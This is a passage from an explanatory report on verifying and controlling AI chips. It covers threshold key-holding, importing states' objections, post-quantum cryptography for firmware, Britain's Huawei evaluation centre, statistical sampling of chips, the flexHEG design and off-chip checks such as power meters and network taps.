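Several governments could share control. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the power to set a chip's rules could belong to anyone from the owner to a quorum of states, and those states might have to approve large training runs jointly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes institutions that might support this. An International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would monitor national rules, and only states with certified rules could import advanced chips.

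Access to chips would give states a strong reason to join. It would also give a lot of bargaining power to the few countries where the chip industry operates. Belfield notes that one to three companies control many steps in making the chips, whereas comparable nuclear goods have 6 to 59 manufacturers. The institutions might take decades to build, and most chips now in use would be obsolete by then.

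Chip owners could also hold the keys themselves. This arrangement suits a company that wants to prove something about its own work, such as how much computation it used to train a model. But it can't restrain an owner who wants to break the rules, because that owner could change them.

Owners could hold one of two keys needed to update a chip's firmware. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that Ansari mentions as a candidate for the guarantee processor, can require both the maker and the owner to sign firmware. Stealing or commandeering the maker's key would then not be enough to change the firmware. The drawback for a regulator is that an owner could refuse an update that fixed a weakness in the control.

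Different organisations can hold different keys. For example, a third party could run the location servers, the chip's maker and owner could both sign firmware, and several governments could issue licences. Dividing the keys this way limits the damage from any one theft, but officials would have to coordinate more organisations whenever something went wrong.

### The objections of importing states

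A state that imports AI chips has little say over the rules another government writes for them. It worries that its hospitals, banks or ministries will come to depend on a foreign authority's permission. The US government has given it some reason to worry by changing its policy on H20 sales to China more than once. If chips ran on expiring licences, a similar change could affect those that customers had already bought.

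China made its objection public by summoning Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Days later, a senior US official confirmed that Washington was exploring better location tracking for chips, possibly through "software or physical changes", according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). This confirmation gave foreign buyers a reason to ask what later chips would contain.

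Friendly countries have reason for concern too. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it that India doesn't recognise. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Nayara could sue in a local court, and its supplier had a large business in India. A data centre whose chips needed licences from a foreign government agency might have neither advantage.

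An importing state already depends on American firms for new chips, repairs and updates, and supporters can point out that export controls can cut off all of these without any licence key. But machines the state already owns normally keep working after an embargo, which gives it time to find another supplier. Expiring licences would take away most of that time.

One concession would be to limit what the key holders can forbid. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the rules a chip could contain. If small jobs were always permitted, a hospital could keep running its software even if every foreign government refused to renew a licence for large training runs. The chip would need a reliable way to distinguish small jobs from large training runs.

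### Splitting a signing key

A threshold signature lets several holders share the power to sign without any of them having the whole key. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of the five holders can make a valid signature, but two can't.

The method relies on the fact that it takes three points to fix the position of a parabola. In a toy example with a private key of 7, a computer picks a random parabola that has the value 7 at *x* = 0:

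f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

It gives each holder one later value: f(1) = 10, f(2) = 15, f(3) = 22, f(4) = 31 and f(5) = 42. The holders of the first three values could recover the key with a short sum:

3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 30 − 45 + 22 = 7

Someone with only two of the values can't do this, because many parabolas pass through any two points. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that two values reveal nothing about the key.

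The holders can sign without revealing their values. In one simple type of scheme, a signature is the private key multiplied by a number derived from the message, using arithmetic that nobody can practically reverse. Each holder multiplies that number by their own value and sends the result. A computer combines three results with the same weights as above (3, −3 and 1) to get the complete signature, which the chip checks with one ordinary public key. The whole private key never has to exist in one place, whereas with Clipper, investigators had to put the whole key together before they could use it.

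If each holder has a probability *p* of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that a thief can sign is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover exactly three, four and five compromised holders. If *p* is 5%, the total is about 0.12%, or 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single holder.

That figure depends heavily on the holders being compromised independently. If there is also a 1% chance that one flaw exposes all five at once, the total rises to about 1.1%, nearly ten times as much. In 2017 researchers revealed that officially certified security chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, had been generating weak keys. Many brands used the chips, so five careful organisations could have bought five different products with the same flaw.

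Political pressure can also defeat the holders' independence. If three of them are in the United States, or in countries that rely on it for defence, the US government may be able to get three signatures without breaking into anything. Choosing holders from rival blocs makes this harder, but rivals are also more likely to refuse to sign.

Any three holders can also block a 3-of-5 signature by refusing to sign, because only two would be left. Raising the threshold makes it harder for compromised holders to produce a signature but easier for holders to block one. The table assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised and a separate 5% chance of being unavailable or unwilling.

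| Holders needed to sign | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can get a signature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A stop command harms chip owners, so it should need signatures from at least four of the five key holders. Expiring licences harm owners when nobody signs a renewal, which favours requiring fewer signatures. But if only two were needed, two allied governments could license a training run that the other three opposed.

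How often the holders have to sign also matters. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, uses its most important signing key at ceremonies held about four times a year, where at least three of seven trusted officers must help unlock it. A ceremony in February 2020 started several days late because a safe wouldn't open. Chip makers could approve firmware in a similar way. Licences would have to be signed more often, by machines that do it automatically. If all five machines trusted the same list of permitted customers, an intruder could get a licence signed by altering the list, without compromising any of the machines.

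### Keys and algorithms fixed in silicon

All these arrangements assume that nobody can sign without the private key. If someone finds a way to forge signatures from the public key alone, the control will fail even if five holders guard their shares perfectly.

Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

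Outsiders therefore can't tell whether AI chips rely on any of the affected algorithms. Petrie's security blocks would use ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, with public keys stored in what Ansari calls MaskROM. There is no public evidence that the joint statement covers ECDSA, though experts already expect a large enough quantum computer to break ECDSA.

Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. They can do much of this by changing software, but nobody can alter MaskROM after the factory prints it onto the chip. A thief therefore cannot replace the authority's public key with their own, but the authority cannot replace a stolen key either.

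Makers can prepare for a stolen key by storing several public keys on the chip and adding tiny fuses that can permanently retire a key. A broken algorithm is a more serious problem. If a chip's permanent start-up program checks firmware with ECDSA, the maker can send out new firmware that uses a better algorithm for everything else. But the start-up program will still accept any firmware with a valid ECDSA signature, so an attacker who can forge one can run their own firmware instead of the maker's, and the better algorithm will never be used.

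On 2 December, the NSA advised operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its announcement, reprinted in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, the agency warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and told operators to prioritize these and plan to replace hardware where necessary. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that the recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

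The deadlines for quantum-resistant encryption are close by the standards of chip design. New equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for the wider federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030.

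These rules cover government systems and do not apply to a cloud company's accelerators in Malaysia. An AI chip's useful life is about three years, so makers could phase in new algorithms as customers bought new generations. But nobody can recall a smuggled chip the way a government can replace its own old equipment, and if the chip's signature check became breakable, its holder would have good reason to keep it.

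The new algorithms also take up more room. A typical ECDSA signature is 64 bytes, while signatures in ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, range from 2,420 to 4,627 bytes. The difference hardly matters on a server, but it matters more in Petrie's design, which puts a complete signature checker in each of thousands of tiny blocks. Engineers also have much less experience with threshold versions of ML-DSA, because it doesn't allow the simple adding-up of shares that works for some older schemes.

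Another family of signatures relies only on hashes, which chips already compute when they start. The NSA (2024) approves the main versions for all classification levels. They suit firmware well, but the signer must never use the same one-time key twice, so restoring a signing machine from an old backup can be dangerous. The largest single set of one-time keys in the standard also allows only about 33.5 million signatures. Petrie's licensing service would use them up in under 25 minutes, although signers can link several sets together.

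Even ML-DSA may not stay secure permanently. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Otto reports that the company found no practical way to break the standard but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. A maker that hardwired only ML-DSA into its chips could face the same problem again.

NIST therefore recommends cryptographic agility, the ability to replace algorithms in software, firmware and hardware while systems keep running. Estonia benefited from it in 2017, when about 760,000 of its national identity cards were found to contain the faulty Infineon chips. The government suspended the cards' certificates, but the chips already supported a second algorithm, so many people could repair their cards online. An AI chip could likewise have two unrelated algorithms in its start-up program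 and accept only firmware that passed both checks. If one algorithm failed, the other would still protect chips that the maker could no longer reach.

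## Inspection and open design when the parties distrust each other

Any arrangement for holding keys works only if the factory built the chip as described and nobody has altered it since. Buyers want to confirm that a control does exactly what the maker declared, and regulators that it still works after years in the buyer's data centre. Since each may suspect the other of cheating, a check is most useful if both can see how it works and repeat it.

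### Published designs and reproducible firmware

A maker can start by publishing the control's design, so that outsiders can look for hidden functions and mistakes. Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of a whole accelerator, because competitors could copy it. Petrie and Aarne would therefore put the control in a separate processor, small and simple enough that its maker could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Engineers could build on existing open designs for a root of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

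Open designs can also attract more outside testing. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, which are easier to study and whose makers tend to be more willing to change them. Academic specialists told the researchers that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to test their products.

Testing helps only if someone acts on the results. Juniper's firewalls still contained Dual EC in 2015, eight years after cryptographers had publicly shown its weakness. A testing laboratory's certificate covers only the version the laboratory received and the attacks it tried. Infineon's faulty security chips had official certificates.

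Publishing the firmware's source code, the text that programmers write, doesn't show that the chip runs firmware made from it. A chip runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler makes from source code. A maker could publish harmless source code and install a binary made from something else. A reproducible build lets the buyer check for this, because anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical binary. The buyer can compile the published code, compute the binary's hash and compare it with the hash in the chip's attestation. A match doesn't show that the code is harmless, or that the circuits producing the attestation follow their published design.

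### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain has long experience of inspecting a supplier it didn't fully trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the government and Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Huawei owned the centre through a subsidiary and supplied it with source code and hardware.

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes the safeguards. The centre's 39 staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre had the final say over which products they examined, and every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. In 2020 the staff produced 30 reports, including 24 on individual products and five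 on equipment as British phone companies had installed it.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's assessments became less favourable over time. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board was satisfied that the arrangements had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security. By July 2018 it could offer only "limited assurance" because of shortcomings in Huawei's engineering, according to The Register's *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018). It gave limited assurance again in 2019, as Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post, and in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The 2020 findings included a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, Converge Digest reported.

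The inspectors, whose expertise the board called world class, kept finding badly written software. Huawei had built an outdated operating system into a very large number of circuit boards, and poor code had caused critical vulnerabilities in equipment that customers connect to. Huawei fixed the flaws that the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw "no overall improvement" in Huawei's engineering quality that year. The board, whose deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive, approved the 2021 report unanimously.

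The board's 2019 report ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects. But an intruder can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one. And because a deliberate flaw can look like an accident, inspectors who find hundreds of mistakes have little chance of proving that none was intentional.

The inspectors also couldn't tell from the source code what British networks were running, so even a clean review of the code would have left doubts about the equipment. The government expected to be able to link the code easily to the installed products and to get an explanation for any differences. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei met that standard for eight product builds. It promised that from December 2020 all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain would meet the standard.

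The centre's work became harder in May 2020, when the United States tightened its export rules against Huawei. The National Cyber Security Centre worried that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some products. In July it advised phone companies to stop buying certain Huawei equipment, and the government announced that it would remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

A similar centre for AI chips would have to examine circuits as well as software, and it would need the maker's cooperation. Huawei accepted inspection to keep selling in Britain, and Nvidia might accept it in a friendly country with a large market. Nvidia would probably be much less willing to give its source code to inspectors working for the Chinese government, and the US government might forbid it.

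### Comparing sampled chips with the design

To check the circuits, a laboratory can open a finished chip, photograph its layers and compare them with the published layout. Baker and colleagues consider reliable comparison an unsolved problem. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the control could run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure might make irregularities easier to spot, and engineers could vary the configuration so that a saboteur at the factory wouldn't know which parts to alter.

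Another option is to buy three processors from different makers, run the same task on each and accept the majority answer. A hidden function in one processor could then show up as a different answer from the other two. But each extra supplier is another company that might sabotage the system.

Taking a chip apart usually destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips are altered and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

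1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The term in brackets is the chance that a single chip is unaltered, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that every chip in the sample is unaltered. If 1% of chips are altered and inspectors examine 300, the chance that they miss every altered chip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total number of chips hardly matters, so a sample of 300 works almost as well for a million chips as for 10,000.

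The formula holds only if inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognise only half of them, a sample of 300 gives a 78% chance of detecting tampering, and if they recognise one in ten, the chance falls to 26%. The sample must also be random, because an owner who knows which chips the inspectors will choose can make sure that those are unaltered. Inspectors can reduce this risk by getting a complete list of serial numbers first, choosing from it themselves and reaching the chips before anyone can swap them.

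Sampling is better at detecting large-scale cheating than at detecting a single altered chip. Suppose an owner with 100,000 chips has disabled the usage meters on 9,600 of them, enough to train a 10²⁵-operation model in a month. Inspectors who examined just 30 chips would have a 95% chance of finding a disabled meter. An owner worried that a spy had altered a single chip would have to examine 95,000 chips for the same chance of finding it.

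The regulator's check may also be cheaper than the search for a hidden circuit. Disabling a meter might break a seal, which an inspector could see, while searching for a hidden circuit could destroy 300 accelerators worth $9 million in total. Putting the control in a separate, replaceable processor would reduce that cost, because a laboratory could take the small processor apart and leave the accelerator intact.

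A seal shows only whether someone has opened the enclosure since the seal went on, so it can't reveal a compromise at the source. Inspectors also have to visit to check it. Ansari rates on-site inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Security cameras, which data centres usually have already, can cover the time between visits.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

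Petrie and colleagues combine many of these methods in their 2025 report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the design that seals a guarantee processor in with the AI chip. The design would be open, and experts from rival states could question each decision in it. They could also take sample components apart to check them against the published documents.

In the strongest version, everything reaches the accelerator through the guarantee processor, so the parties could check the work without trusting the accelerator's own counters. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for outside developers to start is the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre, because operators can replace it with another maker's.

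To count the operations used to train a model, for example, each guarantee processor would count its own chip's operations and attach a log to any data it sent to another chip. Adding up the totals would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends back a total of 3,000. If A added that to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

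To avoid this, the log would list each chip separately and keep only the highest count received for each. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that accelerators normally exchange. After training, the system could sign a statement that the run had stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact total, the data or the model.

The enclosure could respond to an intrusion by destroying the chip as well as erasing its keys. Charged capacitors, which engineers could add to existing boards, could send a surge of electricity through the chip. Another method uses thousands of tiny switches that change permanently when activated, but designers would have to build these into the chip.

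The original idea came from David Dalrymple, one of the report's four authors. He imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. While writing the report, the four concluded that key parts of this idea were probably infeasible, technically and politically, at least for the first versions.

A chip can't detect a user's intentions. A search for security flaws may involve the same calculations whether the user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them. Developers also can't yet define many safety requirements precisely enough for a chip to check them automatically. Nobody could justify trusting such new hardware completely, so early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would need a register of owners and locations, which the original plan was supposed to keep private.

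Buyers also face a risk from firmware updates, which could make a harmless control harmful even if several governments had to approve each update. Ideally, a permanent layer of firmware would reject any update that added a backdoor or a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions, partly because programmers would have to define those terms exactly. They suggest that the best way to protect privacy may be to use flexHEG mainly to verify claims, with no way to force an update on the owner.

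They remain confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, but accept that early ones may have weaker security and support only simpler rules. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, and outlined a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a three-year programme, with about $30 million in funding, to build a mature prototype that industry would then develop into a product. They argue that no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives to build the technology alone.

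In April 2026 Ansari still placed flexHEG among technologies that are plausible but lack a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that uses detailed measurements of power consumption, but it covers only part of the system. Large-scale deployment in 2027 therefore looks very unlikely.

The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes GUARD, a project that plans to build a prototype secure GPU from mature commercial technology. The GPU is meant to protect its user from interference and theft. Some of the engineering could be useful for flexHEG, but protecting a cooperative user doesn't test whether an enclosure can withstand a hostile owner.

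### Checks that don't rely on the chip

Besides a chip's built-in security features, Baker and colleagues describe five ways for states to verify an agreement on AI. All five use separate devices or people.

| Check | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Data moving between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | They need readable traffic, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
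| Power meters and other sensors | Chips working harder or longer than declared | Small violations can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects that staff know about | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and undeclared work | Other states may be unable to verify the evidence |

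Combining methods of detecting violations should help because they fail for different reasons. If three methods each missed 40% of violations and their failures were independent, only 6.4% of violations would escape all three. The benefit would be smaller if one trick, such as a false work record that matched both the network traffic and the power use, could defeat several methods.

Power records are the simplest to understand. If an owner declares that half of a data centre's 20,000 H100s are idle, the 10,000 working chips should use about 7 megawatts. A meter reading of nearly 14 megawatts would not match that declaration. But if the owner claims that all 20,000 chips are running a climate simulation, the same reading may look normal even if they are training AI. Ansari notes that no published study measures how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

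A network tap could help test the owner's claim by recording a random sample of the data passing between machines. The verifier could also re-run parts of the declared job, as in compute accounting, on a computer that both sides trust.

To make that possible, Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of a small computing facility. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust their results. The inspected side would control the surrounding room, limit the data that could leave, and check people on their way out, so it could be more confident that nobody was stealing its models.

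Taps and sensors could also contain hidden functions. Both sides would therefore agree on a simple open design, watch the devices being made and take random samples apart. Vetting them is easier than vetting an accelerator because they have a narrower function and their designers can put security ahead of speed. They are also easier to replace if someone finds a flaw. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

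Methods that rely on people need less new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between employees and verifiers, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. It also matters who receives the reports, since the Swiss police heard about Crypto AG's secret owners decades before the public did.

Most of these checks suit states that have joined an agreement, or companies that accept inspection as a condition of buying chips. Investigators would have to rely mainly on intelligence and whistleblowers to find a secret data centre full of smuggled chips.

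### Cost, secrecy and tamper evidence

The most precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would leave more room to hide undeclared work. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost of 1–2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with strong high-level support. For a data centre with $600 million worth of chips, those limits would be $6–12 million, $30 million and $120 million.

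Inspection can also expose commercial or military secrets. Nuclear inspectors work under constant escort, and Baker and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could do the same. Their proposal would also limit verification to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exempt most users. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, recommends collecting as little information as possible. A location check for export controls, for example, should reveal which country a chip is in but not its exact position.

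Keeping information private makes mistakes harder to find. If a chip reports only that its owner passed a test, the regulator can't tell whether the test missed something. Detailed logs would help the regulator find out, but they might also reveal how a company trains its models.

Openness can also weaken physical security. Ammann and Dalrymple argue that decades of cybersecurity experience show that secure systems need open designs. But Petrie and Aarne note that makers of secure hardware often keep their defences secret, because attackers have a greater advantage against hardware than against cryptography. Publishing the enclosure's design would help buyers look for hidden functions, but would also help a hostile owner look for weaknesses. Developers could publish the full design of the guarantee processor and show the details of the enclosure's sensors only to inspectors from each side,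 though other buyers would then have to trust those inspectors.

These difficulties help explain why Ansari considers tamper evidence a more realistic standard than a completely tamper-proof chip. Petrie and Aarne's development plan also starts with a tamper-evident enclosure. They estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that operators could deploy the result within one to three years.

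Widespread tampering is hard to hide even if most of it leaves no trace. Suppose the owner who disabled 9,600 of 100,000 meters left no trace on 90% of them. The other 960 chips would show signs of tampering, and inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one. But if inspectors visited only once a year, the owner could finish a one-month training run long before they arrived, so the threat of later punishment would have to be strong enough to deter the owner.
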